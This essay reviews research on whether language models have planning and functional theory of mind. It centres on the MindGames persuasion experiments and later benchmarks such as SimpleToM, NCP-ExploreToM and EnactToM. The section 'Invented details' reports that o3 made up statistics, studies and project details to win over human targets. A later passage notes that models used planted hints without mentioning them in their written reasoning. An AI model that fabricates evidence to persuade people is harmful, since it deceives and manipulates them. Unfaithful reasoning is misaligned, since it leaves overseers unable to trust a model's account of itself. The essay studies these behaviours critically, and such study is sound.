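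### Does o3 lack planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues treat success above chance in the Hidden condition as the sign of planning theory of mind, and they conclude that o3 shows no evidence of it. They suggest that o3 has only an associative theory of mind, which is enough when the screen displays the target's values, while people have a causal one. They note in support that people's appeals rose from 3.4 to 6.1 when the target's mind was hidden, whereas o3's rose only from 3.3 to 4.7. o3 also disclosed more facts in the Hidden condition, where it knew less about the target.

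This argument is weakest for the Revealed condition, where a persuader has to work out what the target will choose if it learns some facts and not others. That requires P(chooses A | *do*(tell it these two facts)), which a purely associative model lacks. Since the games combine facts and values in thousands of ways, o3 can't have won 65% of them by remembering what usually works. It may have been doing simple arithmetic, but that arithmetic represents how knowledge and values together produce a choice.

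Moore and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a persuader who does well only in the Revealed condition has a limited capacity for planning theory of mind, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They later divide the task into two parts: eliciting what the target knows and values, and computing which disclosures will change its choice. By this division, o3 is much better than people at computing and very poor at eliciting. I find this a more accurate summary than the contrast between causal and associative styles.

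o3 did ask questions, so "poor at eliciting" needs some explanation. The trouble seems to have been partly that it argued first. In one Hidden game, its opening message said that A would speed up development and raise public trust, and its next two messages made much the same case. It didn't ask whether the bot counted those effects as benefits until the fourth message. The bot disliked both, and o3 could not take back what it had already told it. Later, o3 claimed that A's effect on safety was far larger than its other effects. Effects in the game have no sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

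One game is weak evidence, but o1-preview's averages follow the same pattern. In the Hidden condition, its first message disclosed about 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked about fewer of the target's values and beliefs than people did. Moore and colleagues found that in about an eighth of its Hidden games, o1-preview said so much that the bot settled permanently on its own best proposal, which almost never happened in the Revealed condition. In most of o1-preview's losses, however, the bot could still have switched proposals, and o1-preview never found the right two facts.

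### Four changes to the game

To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues changed the Hidden condition in four ways. Each model played 20 games of each version, and no people played them.

In the first version, the researchers removed minds from the story. The persuader became a scientist who needs an automated screening system to approve one of three experiments that use and produce rare metals. The instructions avoided words like "think" and "believe". The second version kept the original story but added a hint that the persuader might ask what the other player knows and likes. The third showed the model a complete game in which a persuader asks the right questions and then reveals only the necessary facts.

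In the fourth version, the model had to fill in a form on every turn instead of conversing freely. The form listed the possible appeals and disclosures, and the model could use any combination of them. With the form, o1-preview won 16 of its 20 games (80%), about the same as in the Revealed condition. After seeing the example game, it won 60%. Twenty games give only rough estimates, but the 95% intervals, about 58% to 92% with the form and 39% to 78% with the example, are both entirely above the human average of 29%.

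So o1-preview could carry out the whole sequence of asking, calculating, disclosing two facts and withholding the rest. This makes it hard to argue that it couldn't plan over several steps or use what it learned about the target. But it seldom started the sequence without help.

Misunderstood instructions do not seem to fully explain the model's poor performance. The instructions told players that the other player might have any preferences and might not know everything about the proposals, but did not say that asking would help. The hint gave examples of useful questions and told the model to assume truthful answers, yet Moore and colleagues report that prompting models to ask questions did not improve their performance.

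The contrast between the hint and the menu is puzzling, since both told the model it could ask. But the menu changed other things too. It explained the tie rule in advance, which the ordinary instructions did not. It bypassed GPT-4o, so the bot could not misread a question or miss a fact. It also gave the answers in a fixed format that is easier to calculate with than conversation. Any of these might have produced some of the improvement, so we can't tell from the 80% how much the model gained just from having to consider whether to ask. A fairer test would keep the menu's explanations and let the model write its own messages.

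The rare-metals version helps show whether the difficulty has anything to do with minds. A model that fails because it doesn't understand people should do better when the target is a screening system with missing data. DeepSeek-R1 did no better in this version, and only the menu version raised its success rate or led it to make more appeals. GPT-4o and the Llama models won no more often in any version. The metals version increased the number of games in which o1-preview asked about everything the target knew and valued, but the paper describes gains in its success rate only from the example and the menu.

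These results suggest that the models are generally reluctant to gather information before acting, which would also hurt them on tasks that don't involve other minds, such as querying a database or diagnosing a faulty boiler. The evidence is thin because there were so few games and the models were already near the bottom of the scale. It would be much stronger if people had also played the metals version. If they had done worse there than with "another player", that would suggest their success in the original game drew on something specific to minds.

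### Is asking part of theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues argue that asking the right questions, though it may seem trivial, is essential to theory of mind because it implies that the persuader has an accurate model of the target. They therefore reject the objection that the models merely failed to ask, and add that people did better with the same instructions.

This is partly right. If Maria never wonders why Tom eats meat, she has missed something important about persuading him, even if she could have used his answer. Planning to change someone's mind includes noticing which of their beliefs and values one doesn't know. A test that supplies them leaves that step out, so the Hidden condition measures something that the Revealed condition cannot.

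But whether a persuader asks questions is weak evidence of whether it has a model of the target. A shop's website can ask every visitor "What are you looking for today?" without modelling any of them. A persuader who doesn't ask may have a good model of how beliefs and desires produce choices but not think to use it. The adults who tried to move the bag of sticky tape, for example, had a theory of mind but sometimes failed to use it.

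The comparison with people is fairer as a claim about habits than about ability. Given much the same instructions, people tended to find out about the target, while the models tended to start trying to persuade it. That difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a model as a tutor or adviser. But it doesn't establish that the models could not represent a target's beliefs as causes of its behavior. The 16 wins by o1-preview with the menu are evidence that it could, at least for a target this simple.

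In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues are more cautious about the explanation. They write that the results do not identify a single mechanism, and that o3 might have failed because of limits in planning, memory or tracking the information it had, or because it was adapted to more cooperative conversation. They did not give o3 the menu or the example game, so nobody knows whether it would have improved as o1-preview did.

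### Later models

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a newer model. Models had to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For instance, a model might make Olivia believe that a clock is still in the cupboard by sending her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals that involved false beliefs and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants.

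That is impressive, but the task resembles the Revealed condition much more than the Hidden one. The characters do only what the model tells them to do, so the model can work out what each of them has seen without asking. Slater and colleagues suggest that when models fail to influence beliefs in real situations, the cause may be some other demand, such as metacognition, which includes noticing the gaps in one's own knowledge. We would expect GPT-5 to succeed at this task if models had become very good at computing how their actions affect beliefs, whether or not they had become any better at finding out what somebody already believes.

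No one appears to have published a rerun of the bot experiment on GPT-5 or any later model. The failures in the Hidden condition therefore come from models of 2024 and 2025, and models current in late 2026 may not fail in the same way.

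## Why the same model fails with the bot and succeeds with people

When Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people, o3's success rate in the Hidden condition rose from 6% to 51%, while that of human persuaders rose only from 29% to 34%. In this second experiment, the human targets played a role, with the same kind of partial information and assigned values as the bot. In a third experiment they acted on their own values, and o3 won 43% of its Hidden games, compared with 37% for human persuaders. The persuader's task hardly changed, so differences between people and the bot probably explain the results. People volunteer information, and they may settle a tie in the persuader's favour. They can also change their minds about what matters, or believe claims that the bot would ignore.

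### People volunteer information

People usually tell each other more than the literal question requires. If a stranger asks whether there is a café nearby, a helpful person mentions that it closes in ten minutes. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice attributed this habit to a cooperative principle, which holds that speakers try to contribute what the conversation needs.

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, tested how strong the habit is. Participants replied to questions in short written scenes. In one, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. In the second of two experiments, where the scenes made clear why the person was asking, 8% of replies were a bare "no". About 80% suggested an alternative, which varied with the questioner's purpose. However, the instructions asked for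 helpful replies, and nobody was trying to persuade anyone. People facing a persuader might be more guarded.

The human targets in MindGames don't seem to have been very guarded. In a published Hidden game about school lunches, the target began by telling o3 they would choose proposal A, and soon added that A helped animals and kept student choice high. The bot would have revealed this only if asked, and o3 didn't ask. In the second experiment, o3 made an average of 0.4 appeals per Hidden game with people, compared with 4.7 with the bot, yet human targets told it at least as much about what they knew. o3 made 2.2 appeals per game even when its screen already showed the answers, so its questions may have had little to do with finding things out.

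Moore and colleagues use this cooperation to explain why o3 gained so much more than human persuaders did. With the bot, o3 was poor at finding out what the target knew and valued, but much better than people at computing which facts would change the target's choice. When a target volunteers this information, a Hidden game becomes close to a Revealed one, and o3 mainly has to do the computing. Human persuaders gain less because they find the computing hard even when they have the information.

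If that is right, o3 should do about equally well in the two conditions when the target is human. In the second experiment it won 51% of Hidden games and 66% of Revealed games, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third it won 43% of 23 Hidden games and 94% of 18 Revealed games, which fits the explanation badly, though the samples are small.

The models' difficulty in finding out what they need to know may have little to do with reasoning about minds. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine that lacked some of the necessary facts. The models could request one fact at a time and had to decide when they knew enough to answer. They almost always recognised that something was missing. But when a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated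 the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right two more than 40% of the time. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the logic problems when given the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle.

Huang and colleagues' models show the same split between gathering information and computing with it, in problems that involve no other mind. GPT-5 also did well when Slater and colleagues had it plant beliefs by moving objects, a task in which it had nothing to ask. A general weakness at gathering information therefore looks like a better explanation of o3's failure with the bot than a specific weakness at understanding people. The comparison is loose, because Huang and colleagues' models knew that they could request facts, whereas o3 had to think of asking. Mistakes are also harder to undo in MindGames.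 Most of Huang and colleagues' models that started with a useless request made a better one next, but a persuader who starts by disclosing the wrong fact can't take it back.

### Replaying the conversations to the bot

If volunteered information fully explained o3's success with people, o3 would have used it to pick the right two facts, and those facts would have persuaded the bot as well. Moore and colleagues tested this by replaying the conversations. They took the facts the persuader disclosed to each human target, added them to what the target already knew, and calculated which proposal the bot would have chosen. The replay score is the share of games in which the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal.

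In the Hidden games of the second experiment, o3 and human persuaders both had a replay score of 2%, or one game each. Choosing facts at random would have done about as well. People disclosed 1.9 facts per game, and that many random facts would win about 2% of games against the bot. For o3, which disclosed 4.4, the figure is about 7%.

So targets rarely changed their minds because of a well-chosen pair of facts. Cooperation alone can't explain o3's 51%, but o3's skill at computing doesn't seem to have contributed much, since that skill should have produced many such pairs.

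Nobody in these games was trying to persuade a bot, so a low replay score doesn't mean that the persuader lacked skill. A persuader who hears "yes" after one fact has no reason to add another. When shown the target's values, o3 won 65% of its games against the real bot, but only 17% of its Revealed conversations with role-playing targets would have moved the bot. It had the same kind of information both times, so it could evidently have chosen facts that would have moved the bot. Human persuaders changed their approach too, making 1.6 appeals per Hidden game instead of 6.1. This fits the idea that people save effortful reasoning about minds for when they need it.

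The replay also loses some facts, because GPT-4o misses roughly a quarter of the messages that disclose something and the persuader cannot repeat them. If GPT-4o detects each of the two necessary facts about three-quarters of the time, it detects both in a little under 60% of games. Correcting for that would raise a score of 2% to between 3% and 4%, still far below 51%.

More seriously, the replay doesn't account for arguments aimed at a particular listener. In one Hidden game about AI policy, a human persuader asked what the points in the proposals meant to the target, and learned that the target cared about public trust. The persuader then argued that regulating AI now would lead the public to trust it later, and the target agreed to switch. This is very close to what Ho and colleagues mean by planning with theory of mind. The bot would have ignored the argument because its arithmetic doesn't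 allow for one attribute leading to another.

### Ties

Because of its rule for ties, the bot needs two useful facts before it switches, in the worked game and every other. A target who broke ties in the persuader's favour would switch after one. Each fact can shift the comparison between two proposals by at most one point, so if two facts put the persuader's proposal ahead, it must have started exactly one point behind, and either fact alone brings it level.

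Human targets had reasons to break ties by agreeing with the other player. Moore and colleagues told them to choose the best proposal but gave them no rule for ties, and instructed them on screen to listen to the other player. When two proposals look equally good, a target loses nothing by agreeing and keeps the conversation pleasant.

The worked game about AI policy shows how much this could matter. Suppose the persuader states facts at random to a target who always breaks ties in the persuader's favour. This target will choose A if it hears about A's effect on speed, unless it also hears about both of B's hidden benefits. It will also choose A if it hears about C's effect on safety and neither of B's hidden benefits.

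| Facts stated at random | Wins against the bot, by Moore and colleagues' formula | Wins against a target who breaks ties for the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 22% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 35% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 45% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 47% |

These figures are close to the real results in the second experiment, where human persuaders disclosed about two facts and won 34% of Hidden games, and o3 disclosed between four and five and won 51%. The match is partly luck, since real targets won't always break ties this way and other games will give somewhat different numbers. But it suggests that 7.5%, the chance rate Moore and colleagues used, is much too low when the target is human. People and o3 both beat that rate easily, but a persuader who chose facts blindly might have beaten it too.

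Comparing each target's choice with the bot's shows how often ties mattered. In the second experiment, the two choices matched in 61% of games. In another 20% they differed, but the two proposals looked equally good on the information disclosed. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's would have been, counting all nine facts. The success rates and replay scores imply that in about 40% of all games, the persuader won but the bot would not have switched. That is close to the 39% in which person and bot disagreed, so persuaders probably won almost all of those games. On this estimate, ties account for about half of the extra wins.

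The bot never chose better than the person, and Moore and colleagues infer that human error does not explain o3's success. This inference is weaker than it looks. In the worked game, A is worth one point to the target given all the facts and C is worth nothing, so a target who switches from C to A is better off even if a made-up statistic convinced them.

### Changing what people value

A person might come to care more about the environment during a conversation, but the bot's values never change. This difference should help persuaders most in the third experiment, where targets acted on their own values. With the Hidden and Revealed games combined, the gap between actual success and the replay score did widen from the second experiment to the third, from 34 to 41 percentage points for human persuaders and from 49 to 54 for o3. But changed values are probably not the main cause of the gap,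 because most of it was already present in the second experiment, when the researchers assigned the values and paid targets a bonus for choosing the best proposal.

Even the widening may come from poor measurement. Targets in the third experiment answered a survey on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to like, dislike or indifferent. One target told o3 that the health of the oceans was "the most important thing". The simulated bot would give ocean health no more weight than anything else this person liked, so it might not make the same choice as the person, even if o3 had not changed the person's values.

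It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether an argument changed a value or a belief. In one game o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, and Moore and colleagues see this as an attempt to reframe the target's values. But a target could accept the argument, still value safety as much as before, and change only their belief about what the controls achieve. Asking targets to repeat the survey after the conversation would help show which had changed.

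### Invented details

The game's materials state only whether each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each attribute. In the published transcripts, o3 added a great deal to this. It made up sizes for the effects when talking to the bot and failed to persuade it, but similar inventions seem to have worked on people. When the target in the school-lunch game leaned towards proposal A, o3 answered that A's extra options would cause 15–20% food waste. The target objected that A kept student choice high, and o3 claimed that studies show children choose less healthy food when they have too many options. The target soon reported "beginning to change my mind" and chose o3's proposal.

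In a game about ocean energy, a target asked how proposal B would strengthen marine ecosystems. o3 described floating devices with light moorings and textured frames that act as artificial reefs, and claimed that 2% of the project's revenue would fund kelp and coral restoration. Later the target asked for a neutral account, but o3's answer still favoured B, and the target chose B.

Making up evidence doesn't require a model of the listener, but o3's inventions fit the conversation better than a stock speech would have. The claim about studies gave the target a reason to discount the extra choice they liked, and the detail about kelp answered a question about marine life. Associative theory of mind would be enough to produce these replies, since a model that has seen many arguments could learn which replies usually follow which objections.

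The tactic sometimes failed. Another target in the school-lunch scenario worried about protein, and o3 claimed that school dietitians had helped draft proposal B. The target replied that they had never needed dietitians, and o3 lost the game. A few published conversations can't show how often o3 invented details, or whether it won more often when it did.

### Did o3 win by volume?

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded in the third experiment by giving its targets a large amount of information. It disclosed about twice as many facts per Hidden game as human persuaders did, and its messages averaged 42 words, compared with 18 for human persuaders. The explanation also fits the large persuasion studies, in which chatbots that made more checkable claims changed more minds.

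The number of disclosures did not predict which games a persuader won in either the second experiment (p = 0.39) or the third (p = 0.75). In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success.

These results count against the volume explanation but don't rule it out. Persuaders have to keep talking when a target resists, so the games with the most disclosures may have been the hardest ones, which would hide any benefit. The benefit may also be too small to detect. In the worked game, going from two random facts to four raises success with a friendly target from 35% to 45%, and a difference of that size is easy to miss in the 184 usable games of the second experiment. Also, only the nine facts in the game count as disclosures, which excludes the food waste and the kelp, although they may have been what persuaded people.

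### How much one success is worth

A win is evidence of planning theory of mind only if persuaders who have it win more often than persuaders who don't. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio of a win = P(win | has planning theory of mind) / P(win | lacks it)

We multiply our odds before the game that a persuader has the ability by this ratio to get our odds afterward. For a Hidden game against the bot, we can use people's success rate, 29%, as the numerator and the best rate for random disclosure, 7.5%, as the denominator, which gives a ratio of about 3.9. If we thought the persuader was equally likely to have or lack the ability, one win would raise the probability that it has the ability from 50% to about 80%.

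A loss has a ratio of 0.71 / 0.925, or about 0.77, which lowers the probability that the persuader has the ability only from 50% to 43%. Most games end in a loss whether or not the persuader has the ability, so a single loss is weak evidence. Ten losses in a row, however, would put the odds at about 14 to 1 against the persuader having it. o3 won about 12 of its 200 games, which by the same calculation puts the odds at more than a hundred trillion to one against.

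Odds that extreme aren't credible, because the assumptions behind them are too unreliable to support them. The calculation assumes that each game is independent, that everyone with planning theory of mind has a 29% chance of winning, and that everyone without it discloses facts at random. But some of the people in Moore and colleagues' 2025 data never persuaded the bot, and they presumably have a theory of mind. o1-preview's success rate rose to 80% when it had the menu, although the model itself had not changed. Simple strategies that involve no planning may also win more than 7.5% of games. The 200 games are therefore very strong evidence that o3 doesn't play like the average person, but much weaker evidence that it lacks planning theory of mind.

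With role-playing human targets, people won 34% of Hidden games and o3 won 51%. If people again stand for persuaders with planning theory of mind, and o3 for persuaders without it, the ratio of their win rates is about 0.67. Taken literally, winning makes it slightly less likely that a persuader has the ability, and losing makes it slightly more likely. This odd result depends on assuming that o3 lacks planning theory of mind, which is what is in dispute. The gap could also be due to chance, because a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.4 to 1.1 and so includes 1, which would mean equal win rates.

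Comparing against a persuader who states two facts at random to a friendly target assumes less of the conclusion. That persuader wins 35% of the time in the worked game, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. At a ratio of 1, any number of wins would leave the odds unchanged.

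## Tests that pair a question with an action

The rational bot and the human targets in MindGames differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference most affected o3's performance. Another approach is to present the same situation twice, once as a question about what somebody believes and once as a problem that requires action. The characters, objects and beliefs stay the same, so a subject who answers well but acts badly must be having trouble with something that only the action requires.

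*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) named the two abilities literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind means correctly answering questions about others' mental states or predicting what they will do, and functional theory of mind means acting well given those states. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. They think this matters less for people, because we expect someone who can predict a friend's behaviour to use the prediction. People do not always do so, since some adults who knew what the director couldn't see still reached for the bag of sticky tape.

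Their simplest example is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors that lasts 100 rounds, against an opponent who plays the same move every time. The researchers had eight language models predict the opponent's next move and, separately, choose their own. They scored the choices by regret:

regret per round = average of (reward for the best move − reward for the move played)

A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0, and one who picks at random has a regret of about 1. Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97, so its own play was hardly better than random. Mixtral, the best of the eight, predicted 96.7% and had a regret of 0.54. If either model had played the move that beats its own prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05.

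The models are old, and they may have learned to choose the three moves equally often because that is the textbook strategy, which no opponent can exploit. The experiment also shows that functional theory of mind can require very little, since a short program that keeps a table of past moves had a regret of 0.08, far better than any of the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what it achieves and don't require any representation of a mind. On that definition, a good score for acting, like success at persuasion, doesn't show that the subject considered anyone's beliefs.

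### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, has 1,147 short stories with three questions each. In one story, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy crisps. The questions are whether the shopper knows about the mould, whether the shopper will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what the character knew, but only 28.9% of those about what the character would do and 26.2% of those about the judgment. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. On the last two kinds of question, the model therefore chose the wrong answer more often than chance, much as the youngest children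 in the Maxi experiment pointed to where the chocolate really was.

When the researchers added a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt, Llama's behaviour score rose to 63.2%, which suggests that the model often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Showing the model examples with answers raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%. The gap between questions about mental states and applied questions was much smaller on other benchmarks. On one, it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On another, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions.

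The model answers three questions in SimpleToM but never has to do anything about the mould. Predicting that the shopper will pay would count as literal theory of mind for Riemer and colleagues. SimpleToM shows that a model can get one thing right and still fail to use it to make the next inference.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible explanations for the gap between answering and acting. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or its representations of beliefs may not affect how it selects actions. The benefit of reminders favours the second explanation, as does o1-preview's improvement when it had a menu of questions to ask the bot. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use the ability only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. To test the third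 explanation, researchers would have to alter a model's internal representation of a belief during a game and see whether its moves changed, and van Duijn and colleagues know of no one who has done this.

A gap between performance on the question and on the action is hard to interpret if the two tasks differ in more than the need to act. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations, such as counselling sessions. Most could identify a speaker's mental states at least 80% of the time, but when they had to pick the conversation's continuation from four options, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. For this second task, however, the researchers replaced the conversation with only a description of the speaker's mental states. The models did steadily better as the researchers put the conversation back, so some of the drop came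 from having less information. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 83%, handled the missing information far better than the others.

### Planting a belief and answering questions about it

Slater and colleagues built a much closer match in NCP-ExploreToM, the test in which models plant beliefs by moving objects and people. A goal might be for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. As with the clock in the cupboard, the model has to send her away before moving the laptop.

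Each goal also has a version that tests the model with questions. A program generates a story in which the goal comes true, and the model has to say where Olivia thinks the laptop is, where the laptop really is, and where Olivia is. It passes only if every answer is right. The model can treat each question separately, but in the action version every part of the goal must hold at the end, so achieving one part can undo another.

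The researchers wrote 120 goals and placed each in five settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Some goals combine two or three simpler ones or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as what Liam thinks Olivia thinks. People succeeded on 55% of the 440 tasks in which at least one belief has to be false, and GPT-5 succeeded on 80%. People and GPT-5 did about equally well on the true-belief tasks. The comparison is a little uneven because people used a drag-and-drop display, which the researchers introduced after people did badly with a text version in a pilot.

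GPT-5 passed both versions of 276 false-belief tasks, only the questions in 62, only the action in 74, and neither in 28. From these counts we can work out how often it succeeded at acting, depending on how it did on the questions:

P(acts successfully | passed the questions) = 276 / (276 + 62) = 82%

P(acts successfully | failed the questions) = 74 / (74 + 28) = 73%

The same calculation for the other three strong models gives:

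| Model | Passed the questions | Succeeded at acting | Acting, after passing the questions | Acting, after failing the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to the questions are a moderately useful guide to whether it will act successfully. Its chance of success falls from about a half to less than a third when it fails the questions. For GPT-5, the difference is nine percentage points, with a rough 95% interval that just includes zero.

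Predicting that GPT-5 will act successfully whenever it passes the questions, and fail whenever it fails them, is correct for 304 of the 440 tasks, or 69%. Always predicting success is correct for about 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, predictions based on the questions are correct for 55% of tasks, and always predicting failure is correct for 53%.

Comparing models by their average scores is also unreliable. Of these four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst at acting, and GPT-5 did the reverse, so choosing by question score would have meant choosing the model that acted worst. The questions do separate these four from two older and smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which passed the questions in 10% of tasks or fewer and succeeded at acting in one task between them. Question scores can therefore be used to rule out very weak models, but they are little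 help in predicting which of several good models will act well.

Surprisingly, GPT-5 achieved 73% of the goals whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues also gave it larger goals, on which it failed more often. With those included, the two figures are even closer together, at 73% and 68%, so a shortage of failures doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may do better when a task is presented as something to do rather than as a question, because companies increasingly train models to act.

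The design of the twins may also have contributed. In the question version, GPT-5 had to follow a story that a program had written, whereas in the action version it could choose a sequence of events that was easy to keep track of. Chance matters too, because each model attempted each version only once. If GPT-5 would fail a different fifth of the tasks on a second attempt, its first attempt would be a poor predictor of its second, and we couldn't expect the questions to predict well either. Repeating the action version would show how much of its success is predictable.

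### A benchmark with the opposite result

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, report a gap in the opposite direction. Their benchmark places two or more AI agents, usually three, in a simulated house, where each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent answers questions about what the others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. On the hard tasks, all seven models scored 0% for reliable action and averaged 45% on the belief questions.

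In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. One knows it is cabinet 43 but spends fifteen turns on other jobs without telling the others. A second guesses cabinet 40 and sends the third there with the frame. By the time the first agent shares the number, it is too late to correct the mistake. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to similar breakdowns, in which agents withheld something a partner needed, wasted messages, or forgot what a partner could do.

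However, the 0% and 45% are not directly comparable, because "reliable" means succeeding in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. The table averages the seven models' published results under each rule.

| Tasks and scoring rule | Action | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, average attempt | 19% | 19% |
| Standard tasks, all three attempts | 6% | 6% |
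| Hard tasks, average attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Hard tasks, all three attempts | 0% | 16% |

Requiring three successes in a row makes a low score look like a complete inability. A model that succeeds by luck in 5% of attempts will succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000, and the published percentages imply only 40 tasks of each difficulty. Juneja and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, because a household robot needs to coordinate reliably. On the hard tasks, o3 succeeded six times, each time on a different task, which looks a lot like luck. But the same rule would also lower GPT-5's score in Slater and colleagues' test, to 51% if its failures were random and by less if it kept failing the same tasks.

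The scoring rule can't explain the remaining difference between 5% and 45%. Much of it probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks, because they selected for tasks that models fail but not for difficult belief questions. An AI agent wrote the tasks from examples, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. Each task then had to be one that a model failed with its normal, partial information and completed when every agent knew everything.

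GPT-5's results in Slater and colleagues' test show how strong this effect can be. If they had published only the 90 false-belief tasks in which GPT-5 failed to act, they would have reported 69% for answering (62 of 90) and 0% for acting. The model would have appeared to understand beliefs without being able to use them, although over all 440 tasks it acted slightly better than it answered. Publishing only the tasks whose questions it failed would have produced the opposite gap, with 0% for answering and 73% for acting.

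Selection doesn't fully explain the low action scores in EnactToM. Juneja and colleagues ran the models again on the finished tasks, which gave models that had failed through bad luck another chance. Models that had no part in the selection, including o3, also did badly, so the tasks must be difficult to act on. But the gap between acting and answering appears only in the hard set. On the standard tasks, the average scores for the two are equal, and two Gemini models acted considerably better than they answered. Scores on the belief questions were more than twice as high in the hard set as in the standard set, so the questions about the "hard" tasks were easier to answer. Three of the seven models had incomplete runs that counted as failures, but leaving them out produces the same pattern.

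The two benchmarks also require very different amounts of coordination. In Slater and colleagues' test, one model sees everything, controls everything and directs characters who always obey. In EnactToM, several agents have to search rooms, carry objects, ration messages and finish on time, and one agent's mistake can make them all fail. Juneja and colleagues partly address this by checking that agents can complete each task when they share all the information. This check rules out impossible tasks and objects nobody can reach, but sharing all the information also removes the need to decide what to say and to whom.

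In another experiment, they relaxed their usual ban on private information that tells an agent how to coordinate, such as whom to inform about the fridge. The average success rate rose from 27% to 44%, so working out what a partner needs to know was evidently part of the difficulty. But agents still failed more than half of the time, even when the task could give them the plan. The study has no human comparison, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

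### Changing only who knows what

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that removes almost all of that coordination load. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. Their best strategy is to choose a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players because each can expect the other to notice it.

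A tailor and a surgeon might see "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The words and the aim stay the same in all three versions of the game, but the best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon's profession is the only one that both know about |
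| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows. Kosinski's true-belief controls varied what a character knew, but in this game the model has to act on what the other player knows. The game doesn't resemble the Sally story, so a memorised outline is unlikely to help. A player who always picks the word that suits both professions will do well in the first version and badly in the others.

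Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the expected word almost every time in the first two versions. In the second version, most of the other models did so in only about 20–30% of games, which is still better than the roughly 6% expected from two players choosing at random. The usual mistake came from the player who knew more, the tailor, who picked "fabric" or "stitches" without allowing for the surgeon's ignorance.

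When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. Most failures happened because at least one player chose the word for its own profession. Reminding a model about someone's knowledge also helped in SimpleToM.

But the third version may be unfair to a clever player. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player works in medicine, and "stitches" would then be a sensible choice. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so we don't know whether people would converge on "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, also wrote the scenarios, so its judgment of which word suits both professions defined the right answer. This may have given it an advantage over the other models. There are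 only ten scenarios, and two of them pair a tailor with a surgeon.

Because a pair can match by accident, Rocca and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each piece of reasoning considered the other player's mind and whether it agreed with the facts in the prompt. In the version where both players knew everything, weaker models sometimes won by considering only which words went together. In the second version, failures often involved a mistake about what the other player knew. One model playing a tailor had been told that the surgeon did not know its profession, but it wrote "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor" and chose "fabric".

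This check can show that a model won without using theory of mind, which a score alone can't do. But written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their explanations. Rocca and colleagues also haven't yet measured how often human judges agree with Gemini's ratings.

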